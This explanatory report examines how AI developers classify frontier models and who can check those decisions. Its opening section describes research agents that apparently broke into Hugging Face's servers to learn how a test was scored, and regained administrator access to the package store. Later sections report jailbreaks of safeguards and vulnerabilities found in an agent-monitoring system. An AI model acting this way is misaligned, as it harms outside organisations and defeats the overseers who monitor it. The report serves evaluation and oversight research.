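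Between 11 and 13 July, the agents used publicly exposed passwords and previously unknown flaws to enter Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI says in its technical report that they ran code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. An internal research model did most of this. It was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had trained it to be highly persistent and to work with other agents. A reclassification trigger based only on scale might have missed this difference in training.

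OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research examine the agents' messages and reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had already worked out how to produce the expected answers. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test scored answers, because they wrongly believed it would also check how they got the answers.

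Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but they advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of the package store. OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed testing two days later.

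Near misses can reveal an ability before a model uses it to do serious damage. Large test runs also produce many harmless oddities, and investigating every one would take a lot of work. The greater danger is that security staff fix the immediate fault without telling the people who assess models. By late June, agents had already used a previously unknown flaw to gain administrator access. This was evidence of their ability as well as a security problem, and OpenAI had it before the attack on Hugging Face.

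The incident does not appear to have changed any model's tier. On 7 August, OpenAI still described Sol as High, not Critical. It does not appear to have announced a tier for the internal model, which it shut down in July. It treated Astra's possible Critical rating as a separate matter because Astra had played no part in the attack. But a different model from Astra's family regained administrator access to OpenAI's package store on 19 July, using material that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI says that model had different post-training.

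OpenAI had good reason to reassess the internal model. Its technical report concludes that agents working together can "successfully attack hardened production environments", which is very close to the second way a model can qualify as Critical under OpenAI's criteria. The case for reclassifying Sol was weaker. Sol agents reproduced another agent's attack and copied some private data, but one tried and failed to gain broader access.

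It is hard to decide whether the achievements of hundreds of agents count as the capability of one model, and OpenAI's threshold does not address this directly. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone. Counting such achievements would be safer, since an attacker who can afford one agent may be able to afford hundreds. But the developer would still have to test whether an ordinary attacker could reproduce the conditions, including reasoning budgets far beyond those in OpenAI's products.

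The investigators did not answer that question. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. Earlier events in training and the later attacks on OpenAI's own systems were outside their remit.

OpenAI placed Sol under stricter internal controls but left it in the same tier. By 18 August, OpenAI required monitoring during all reinforcement learning and evaluations that gave tools to models at least as capable as Sol. It also strengthened the barriers between test systems and the internet. In November, OpenAI wrote that it considered it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access.

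In tests after the incident, OpenAI found that its production software and instructions could reduce the model's attempts to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This is evidence that the model behaved better under those conditions, but it doesn't show that the model had lost the ability to attack.

Incidents are an unreliable trigger on their own because someone has to notice them and connect them to a model. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents four days later. A company could also avoid a reassessment by describing an incident only as a failure of containment. One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that this warning "might be the last one we get". Even if more warnings come, developers should not wait for them before checking their tiers.

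### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 because of US export controls, not because it had changed the model's classification. It released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

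According to Anthropic, the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The researchers had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. The original order gave no specific explanation, Anthropic said in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, also attributes the suspension to export controls. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

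Anthropic responded with a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The company mentions no change in the model's tier, and its policy has no capability threshold for cybersecurity. It also found that weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the attack demonstration. If those results are right, the researchers had found a weakness in the safeguards but no unusual ability in the model.

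That conclusion depends largely on Anthropic's own tests, and the government may have had concerns that it did not disclose. Anthropic says researchers at CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. That supports the decision to restore access but provides little evidence about the underlying model's ability.

A safeguard failure should reopen a model's classification when it reveals an ability that the developer missed in tests without safeguards. Otherwise, the developer needs to fix the safeguard and check for similar weaknesses. False alarms can be disruptive. In the Fable case, users lost access for 19 days over a technique that, on Anthropic's account, exposed only routine defensive work. A developer can also make the opposite mistake by blocking one published technique and dismissing the rest of the finding as minor.

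Anthropic has proposed a common scale for judging these failures. It would consider how much ability the technique adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, and how easy it is to find and use. The scale would help companies decide how quickly to respond, but a comparison with the developer's earlier tests of the same model without safeguards is more useful for deciding the model's tier.

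Comparisons with other models can also be a warning. Kimi K2.7, one of the weaker models Anthropic tested, comes from a family of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Outsiders can test such models for longer, retrain them and remove their refusals. If they discover a dangerous ability in one, developers of similar or stronger closed models should check whether their own tests missed it. Models with similar benchmark scores can still differ greatly in particular skills, so the comparison justifies a new test but does not settle the result.

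Developers may use open-weight models to argue that their own products add little risk. The availability of open-weight models may be a reason to relax some safeguards, but it does not make a closed model less capable. It could also distort tests of how much a closed model helps people. If the comparison group can use a powerful open-weight model, the closed model's measured benefit may fall even though its capabilities have not changed. Developers should keep the same comparison group when they retest a model, or report results for both the old group and the new one.

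## Who could verify a tier decision, and what would make the check credible?

Once new evidence has reopened a model's classification, someone has to judge whether the developer chose the right tier. The possible checkers are a separate team inside the company, private or non-profit evaluators, government institutes, licensed auditors, and embedded evaluators, who belong to an outside organisation but work inside the developer. None has everything the job requires, because those who know most about a model usually depend on its developer, and none can currently make a company change a tier.

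### The candidates compared

| | Internal team | Private or non-profit evaluator | Government institute | Licensed auditor | Embedded evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Knows the model best | Strong in particular fields | Strong in cybersecurity and weapons | Strong on records, unproven on dangerous capabilities | Strong if the company admits specialists |
| Access | Full | Usually limited to querying the model | Early access by voluntary agreement | Would depend on the terms of the licence | Close to that of staff at best |
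| Independence | Low | Moderate, since the developer controls access | High from companies, lower from politicians | Depends on who chooses and pays | Moderate, since the developer chooses its guests |
| Speed | Hours or days | Days or weeks | Days for a narrow test, months for a full one | Probably slow | Fast once inside |
| Security clearance | Some staff | Uncommon | Easiest to arrange | The licence could require it | Uncommon |
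| Power to act | Advises executives | Can publish, sometimes only with consent | Can publish and warn ministers | Could refuse to approve a claim | Can publish, within agreed limits |

A separate internal team could start work at once. If its members had not designed the original tests, it would be most useful for catching honest mistakes, such as a poor prompt or a missing tool. It is much less useful when the company would prefer a particular answer, because the team works for the executives whose decision it is checking. thezvi writes that OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration. Even if OpenAI had good grounds, other employees may now hesitate to share doubts with outsiders.

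Outside evaluators don't have that problem, but they need the developer's permission to see an unreleased model. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. METR evaluated a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual guardrails and could read the model's raw reasoning, which is better access than many evaluators get. But it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what it published.

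Government institutes are better placed to check weapons capabilities. They can employ people with clearance to see classified research, who may recognise a dangerous answer that a biologist without clearance would miss. OpenAI says its government partners have deep expertise in machine learning, national security and metrology, the science of measurement. However, AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, test OpenAI's models under voluntary agreements.

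A government body can also come under political pressure. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (April 2026) relayed a report that the US Commerce Department had chosen a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher to lead CAISI, then changed its mind during onboarding. The US government did force Claude Fable 5 off the market in June 2026, but it used export controls, and CAISI has no comparable power of its own.

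Licensed auditors for dangerous capabilities are mostly a proposal. Fathom, a non-profit, has pushed for legislation to create "independent verification organizations" that would check AI companies' work. A licence could set minimum standards of competence, and the risk of losing it would give auditors a reason to report findings a client won't like. But auditors need a standard to audit against, and "functionally substitute for scarce human expertise" is much harder to apply than an accounting rule. They could more easily confirm that a developer ran the tests it described, on the model it named, and reported all the results. That would be useful because every other reviewer of the developer's evidence has to assume these things.

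### Checking the model and checking its safeguards

A model's tier depends on its abilities, not its safeguards, but a developer's report that outsiders assessed the model may refer to tests of either. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) uses "third party assessments" for evidence on both.

The first joint test by the US and UK institutes covered both a model's abilities and its safeguards. In November 2024 they published results for an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, the model completed 90% of the non-expert cybersecurity tasks and 36% of those at apprentice level. The institutes also tried to get around the model's refusals and obtained "answers that should have been prevented".

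AISI learned much more about the abilities of GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, than about its safeguards. It judged the model the most capable in the world on individual cybersecurity tasks. The model could also complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimated would take an expert 20 hours. OpenAI nevertheless released a version to the public, relying on its safeguards to block dangerous requests from ordinary users.

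AISI tested those safeguards too. In six hours, its experts developed a universal jailbreak, a method of getting around the protections across many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own campaigns with outside testers confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. AISI could not properly test that version, so at release only OpenAI had vouched for the fix.

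None of this bears directly on GPT-5.5's tier, but it mattered a great deal to the release decision, which relied on the safeguards. In the Transformer article, Shakeel Hashim accepts that the model may have been safe and argues that no developer should make such a decision alone. The case more firmly supports a narrower conclusion, that a safeguard check should include the version users will receive. If AISI's experts needed six hours to find the first jailbreak, even a few days with the final version would have shown whether a similar effort still worked.

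Safeguard checks also benefit from access to a company's internal systems. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents for misbehaviour, and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in the spring, with similar results.

### How much access does a tier check need?

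*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three things a developer can give an evaluator: access to the model, information about it, and time. It proposes three access levels, AL1 to AL3, which combine the first two. The last column of the table applies this scheme to tier decisions.

| Level | What the evaluator receives | When the authors think it may be suitable | What the evaluator could conclude about a tier |
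|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries and answers ("black-box" access), minimal information | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk | The model has an ability, if it demonstrates one; little about what it lacks |
| AL2 | Some internal data, such as the probabilities behind each answer ("grey-box" access), substantial information | A significant jump in capability | A better estimate of how close the model is to a threshold, and whether the developer's tests had obvious gaps |
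| AL3 | Full access to the model's internals and the ability to retrain it ("white-box" access), comprehensive information | A major leap in capability, or a release that depends on the result | The strongest available case that the model is below a threshold, though still not proof |

Even at AL1, evaluators can establish that a model has a dangerous ability. They can learn more at this level if the developer removes the model's refusals and lets them read its reasoning. Charnock and colleagues note that the reasoning can help evaluators tell a true limit in ability from a refusal or poor effort.

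Grey-box access can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of answering a short question correctly. An evaluator who sees only the answers would need 299 consecutive failures to conclude with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 1%. An evaluator who can see the probability the model assigns to each possible answer could find the 1% in a single query. This method requires a short, known answer, so it doesn't work for a cyberattack that takes thousands of steps and could succeed in many different ways.

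White-box access helps most with models that refuse or deliberately underperform. An evaluator can train the model on examples of the work and see whether its performance suddenly improves. If the model still fails after serious training, it is much more likely to lack the ability, although the evaluator may have chosen the wrong examples or trained it for too short a time.

Evaluators need information as much as access. If they can see the developer's results, methods and failed runs, they can look for tests that nobody has tried. Otherwise, they may spend a week repeating work the developer has already done well.

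Limited time restricts what evaluators can check. Charnock and colleagues describe pre-release access ranging from none to more than 20 business days, and note that Apollo Research and AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Five days of white-box access might be less useful than a month of ordinary queries, because retraining a model and building new tests takes time. More time can also prevent false alarms, since evaluators can rerun a surprising success and check whether a fault in the test caused it.

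The authors believe their access levels match three standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. The code doesn't define appropriate access, so a developer could offer AL1 for its strongest model and call that appropriate. AL1 is too little access to support a finding that such a model is below a threshold.

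### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

Developers usually choose the outsiders who examine them, as factories in the Indian state of Gujarat once did. The state required many factories to commission a yearly environmental audit, and each one chose and paid a private auditor to measure its pollution.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative to plants hiring their own auditors. They randomly divided 473 industrial plants into two groups. One group kept hiring its own auditors. In the other, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. They also sent independent technical staff to repeat a random sample of the measurements, and in the second year they tied the auditors'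 pay to accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, which suggests that many auditors were inventing results to please their clients. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

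The experiment is unusually good evidence that an auditor's incentives can change what the auditor reports, and that more honest reports can change what companies do. It changed several things at once, so its main comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements or bonuses for accuracy.

The Gujarat study also concerned a simpler problem. The plants answered to a regulator that could punish them, and everyone agreed on how to measure airborne particles and where the limit was, so the auditors mainly needed a reason to tell the truth. An honest AI evaluator may still get the answer wrong, because no instrument measures how far a model is from Critical. Random assignment also requires enough interchangeable auditors, and few organisations can judge whether a model could replace a rare weapons specialist.

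Money may matter less in AI than it did in Gujarat. METR, for instance, takes no payment from the companies for its evaluations, but it needs them to provide access to unreleased models and free computing power, which it says "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship" with them. A central fund wouldn't remove that incentive, because the developer could still decline to invite the same evaluator again. An outside body would have to control the choice of evaluator as well as the fee.

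The repeat measurements would be easier to copy. A second evaluator could rerun a random sample of the first one's tests on the same saved version of the model, so the first evaluator would know that someone might catch a careless or flattering result. The developer would have to keep the saved version available after newer ones replaced it, which Charnock and colleagues also recommend for replication.

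### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to let outsiders work inside the company with access much like an employee's. On 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) set out what would make such arrangements credible. More than 100 people signed this open letter, including Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped develop modern AI. It asks for five things:

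1. Independent evaluators, with full editorial control, no other significant business with the company, and no payment that depends on their findings.
2. Several evaluators with different expertise, who can say publicly where they disagree with each other or with company staff.
3. Openness about methods, findings and access, with direct communication to the board and only time-limited redactions for specific reasons such as security and privacy.
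4. Protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of funding.
5. Access equal to that of the company's own highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff.

The signatories include senior staff of Transluce, METR and SecureBio, who signed in a personal capacity. They know from experience where evaluations go wrong, but their organisations also stand to gain if companies must give more evaluators access on better terms. This interest is a weak reason to doubt the conditions, since most of them would be ordinary requirements for a financial auditor. The fifth is the most demanding, because financial auditors seldom see everything a client's senior employees can see.

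Anthropic's choice of the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator conflicted with the letter's condition on outside business. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Anthropic will pay for it directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. If the Accenture team embarrassed Anthropic, it could damage a much larger commercial relationship.

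The agreement with METR, announced on 15 October, is much stronger. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three grades of access at Anthropic, with METR in the highest. Six METR employees have offices, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see this team's work.

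SecureBio is in the lowest grade. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. That chapter includes the finding that Anthropic's models had not crossed CB-2 under the revised wording, which is one of the decisions that most needs an outside opinion. Tighter control over weapons information is reasonable, but Anthropic could protect that information with redactions, as it does with METR. A right of approval also gives Anthropic control over SecureBio's conclusion. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review.

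OpenAI's agreements of 16 November are narrower. The table sets two of them beside Anthropic's.

| Evaluator | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Near-employee access, except to customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Limited to a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve |
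| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and staff | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for confidential details to be removed, but not just because they are unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | About six weeks, with selected models, test results and staff | No public results about models used only inside OpenAI |

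Under an unusual restriction, Apollo can publish what an employee tells it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The restriction could prevent Apollo from publishing gossip as fact, but it also gives OpenAI some control over a whistleblower's evidence.

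The evaluators also can't read OpenAI's internal chat. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that conversations with staff "help you find your blind spots". She said only two of the four organisations really seem able to have them. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to people outside the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

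Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often approve individual members of a research team and gives each organisation different terms. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) The approval power is the more serious problem, because a company can use it to exclude a difficult evaluator before the work starts. Different terms can be reasonable, since an evaluator who studies a model's internals needs different access from one who reviews test results.

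Goodfire's role is closer to technical help than to a check. Goodfire will publish some findings, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

Withholding a model's architecture from outside evaluators is reasonable, but it can still leave a gap in what they can check. An evaluator can test a model for weapons knowledge without knowing how Anthropic designed it. But Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends partly on how fast algorithms are improving, and some of those improvements may be in the architecture. Clubic reports that Anthropic will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. This exception could matter in practice because METR reviews the part of Anthropic's risk reports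 that covers automated research.

### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

A sound finding achieves little if the developer can ignore it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on 18 November 2026, looked for public evidence of how companies and governments respond to such findings. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They identified 1,120 separate findings and narrowed the set in stages.

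| Group | Number |
|---|---|
| All findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that may be a credible hazard under the companies' own frameworks | 211 |
| Adverse findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant findings without a specific and proportionate public response from the company | 154 (86%) |
| Significant findings with such a response | 25 (14%) |

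The researchers counted a response only if the company documented a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or an access restriction, and explicitly connected it to the finding. They also found effects on public policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one of those 40 involved binding action.

The study's 86% is better read as the share of serious warnings for which outsiders can't tell whether the company did anything, not the share that companies ignored. A company may fix a flaw quietly, especially if an announcement would help attackers, or without crediting the people who found it. Researchers also have to judge which risks are significant and which responses are proportionate. Not knowing how a company responded is still a serious problem for a tier decision, because the public can't distinguish a developer that considered and rejected a contrary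 finding from one that never read it.

The Belfer Center study recommends formal procedures for access, response, repair and follow-up, based on oversight in industries such as medicine, energy and finance. A duty to respond would burden a developer very little, since it could keep its decision and publish a short explanation of why the outside evidence didn't change it. Casper also co-wrote the paper on access levels and signed the Forum's letter, so the three documents are less independent of each other than they look.

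### Shortages, leaks and capture

Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, told NPR that the world has only a few dozen AI evaluation organisations. Even a good one can have too few people for the work. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators with the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but Krell points out that bank examiners work in whole teams and follow procedures established over decades.

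The Hugging Face investigation supports his point. The three investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, and one investigator said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. More evaluators would help, and METR alone raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months before August 2026. A tier check is also a much smaller task than auditing a whole company, so six people might well be enough to examine the evidence for one threshold, even though they couldn't review everything Anthropic does.

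Developers worry that evaluators will leak trade secrets or dangerous information. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, people familiar with the negotiations said the companies feared that embedded staff would take secrets to rivals, and had discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from being embedded at one company while working at another. An employee who sits in on every interview would discourage candid answers. The bar on working at two companies at once is easier to defend, though it would make the shortage of evaluators worse.

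Charnock and colleagues suggest less intrusive protections, such as temporary accounts, logs of every file an evaluator opens, and secure rooms for the most sensitive documents. METR (2026) already requires approved devices and physical or built-in security keys, and lets its researchers see only the test records of models they are authorised to study. These measures reduce the risk but don't remove it. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public systems, but METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Developers have leaks too, as Transformer noted in April after an incident involving Anthropic's Mythos.

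Secrecy also gives companies a reason to edit evaluators' reports. Reuters reports that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, though both had publicly endorsed editorial independence. Anthropic says this doesn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI says it wasn't seeking approval over whole reports. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report on the Hugging Face incident, although the researchers said their main conclusions remained. Evaluators can limit the damage by disclosing each significant cut, as METR can do in its work with Anthropic.

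A harder problem is that all of this depends on the developers' consent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only a legal mandate for outside evaluation would change this. Transluce's experience is consistent with that. Its chief executive signed the Forum's letter in September, but in November Transluce accepted terms at OpenAI that fell well short of the letter's conditions. Transluce may have been right to accept, since a limited assessment is better than none and a second, broader one should follow in 2027. But OpenAI could have refused even the limited assessment. A mandate would strengthen evaluators' position, provided it also specified how much access they must get.

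Evaluators may become too friendly with the companies they examine. METR has disclosed that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and that some people involved in one evaluation had close personal relationships with company employees. It has since adopted a policy on conflicts of interest. Excluding everyone with such ties would remove many of the people best able to do the work. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked in nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. Disclosure helps readers discount a favourable verdict, but they can't tell from it whether the verdict is wrong. A second evaluator with different ties, chosen by someone other than the developer, is more likely to find out.

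## What happened when an outside evaluator reviewed Anthropic's threshold decision?

In August 2026, Anthropic judged that it had not reached its threshold for automated AI research. METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's private data, and on 5 November it concluded that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it had met the threshold. It based this new determination on progress it expected in future models, so it was not conceding that METR was right about July.

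The relevant documents include three versions of Anthropic's prospectus, the filing a company makes with the stock-market regulator before it sells shares to the public. Zinner compared the wording of all three.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Position on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| July | System card for Claude Opus 5 | The model has not crossed it |
| 14 August | Anthropic's risk report | AI speeds up progress by less than a factor of two |
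| 26 October | Prospectus | Anthropic may not notice a large acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | Anthropic "may imminently meet" it, and has missed an acceleration before |
| 5 November | METR's two reports | The July models had plausibly crossed it; progress since October 2025 is about 1.9 times as fast as before |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | The model has not met it, though this is uncertain |
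| 10 November | Second amendment | Anthropic has met it, on expected progress |

### What counts as a doubling

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is for its models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. Nobody in this dispute claims that they can. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has four conditions:

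1. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research.
2. That rate is also twice the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without such contributions.
3. Automation of research or engineering could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
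4. If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

The second condition guards against false alarms from an ordinary run of good years. The third is easy to meet because Anthropic only has to find that automation is a plausible cause.

Doubling the rate of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of research. In the policy's example, a ninefold yearly scale-up becomes 81-fold. Normally, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold a year. If computing power still grows threefold, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient in one year, which would normally take three. If AI only doubled the pace of algorithmic work, the yearly scale-up would be 3 × 9 = 27, or 1.5 times the old rate (9^1.5 = 27), and Anthropic would still be well below the threshold.

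Anthropic revised the threshold in the first half of 2026. Its August risk report lists an "updated threshold for automation of AI R&D" among the changes to its policy since the previous report, in February. Anthropic had also changed the consequences of crossing a threshold. Under the policy of May 2025, it could deploy a model that had passed a capability threshold only after putting the required safeguards in place. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, note that the old policy also contained a commitment to pause development. The measures that Anthropic now attaches to the automated research threshold are plans, and they do not include a pause. A company that no longer has to stop when it crosses a threshold has less reason to avoid saying so, which should make its determinations somewhat more candid, but those determinations also have less effect on what the company does.

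### Anthropic's answer in August

Anthropic's August report covered its models up to 15 July. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic claimed that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code the company merged into its production systems, and that AI made its research significantly faster, but not twice as fast. Anthropic was fairly confident that something other than AI had caused the speed-up of 2025, but believed that its models had been a key factor in sustaining the faster pace.

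Anthropic could no longer support this conclusion by pointing to research tasks that its models failed. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's risk report, Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, and it called the risk "low" with noticeably less conviction than before. Its remaining evidence was trends and staff judgement, which are harder for a reader to check.

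METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of such evidence in May, when it reviewed the same section of the February report. In that section, Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, relying partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer choices, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate greatly before AI could do the whole job.

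METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the February conclusion based on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. An outside reviewer's agreement with a conclusion therefore does not necessarily mean that the reviewer thought the developer had shown it to be correct.

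### What METR measured

METR staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to METR's summary, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the information they could see included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, internal surveys, spending on AI agents and forecasts for a future model. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff and met often with two researchers who, it believed, knew more than anyone else at Anthropic about measuring the acceleration. Anthropic withheld a small amount of relevant information that it considered too sensitive to share.

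METR's main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. Since then, they have risen 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which amounts to nearly two years of progress at the earlier rate every year.

Unreleased models changed the result. Anthropic had finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. thezvi notes that the estimate in the system card for a Claude Haiku model was about 1.7 and rose to 1.9 with the newest internal models included. Someone who tracked only public releases would have found less acceleration, or could have attributed it to one unusually strong model.

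The threshold also requires that automation plausibly caused the speed-up. METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply increased its training compute faster than before. It attributed most of the acceleration in October 2026 to AI, with significant uncertainty, and thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. Staff told METR that the gains came mainly from people working with AI, and much less from AI working alone.

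Staff who used Anthropic's strongest internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. This estimate would be weak evidence by itself, because it comes from interviews and informal polls on the company's chat system, and METR had warned in May that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, tried to check it from the other direction. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, asks how much faster researchers must be working if overall progress has doubled. Since computing power supplies part of the progress, she estimates that algorithmic progress would have to be two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, the pace of discovery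 is proportional to the square root of each:

pace = labour^½ × experiments^½

If computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, a pace two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour (2² to 3²). Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so she raises the figure to perhaps ten, close to the 12 that staff reported.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Cotra calls the figure of ten very uncertain, and it depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. She also starts from the doubling, so her calculation can show that a doubling is consistent with a 12-fold gain, but not that either happened.

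METR says its estimate could be too low if research is still speeding up or if newer models can do more in practice than the index suggests. It could be too high if METR gave too little weight to causes other than AI, or if Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. The index also concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, where models have improved most. Given these doubts, METR adds that it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3, a wider range than the statistical interval.

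### An estimate of 1.9 and a threshold of 2

METR's interval includes the threshold, so the measurement does not establish whether Anthropic had crossed it. If the normal yearly scale-up is ninefold, as in the policy's example, progress at 1.9 times the normal rate is a scale-up of about 65-fold (9^1.9). The interval runs from 27-fold to about 470-fold, and the threshold is 81-fold. This is only an illustration, since METR measured benchmark scores and not scale-up, but it shows that the data are consistent with Anthropic being either well short of the threshold or far past it.

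The answer then depends on what Anthropic has to show.

| Standard of proof | Result for October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic must be 95% confident that the rate has doubled | Not met, because the interval starts at 1.5 |
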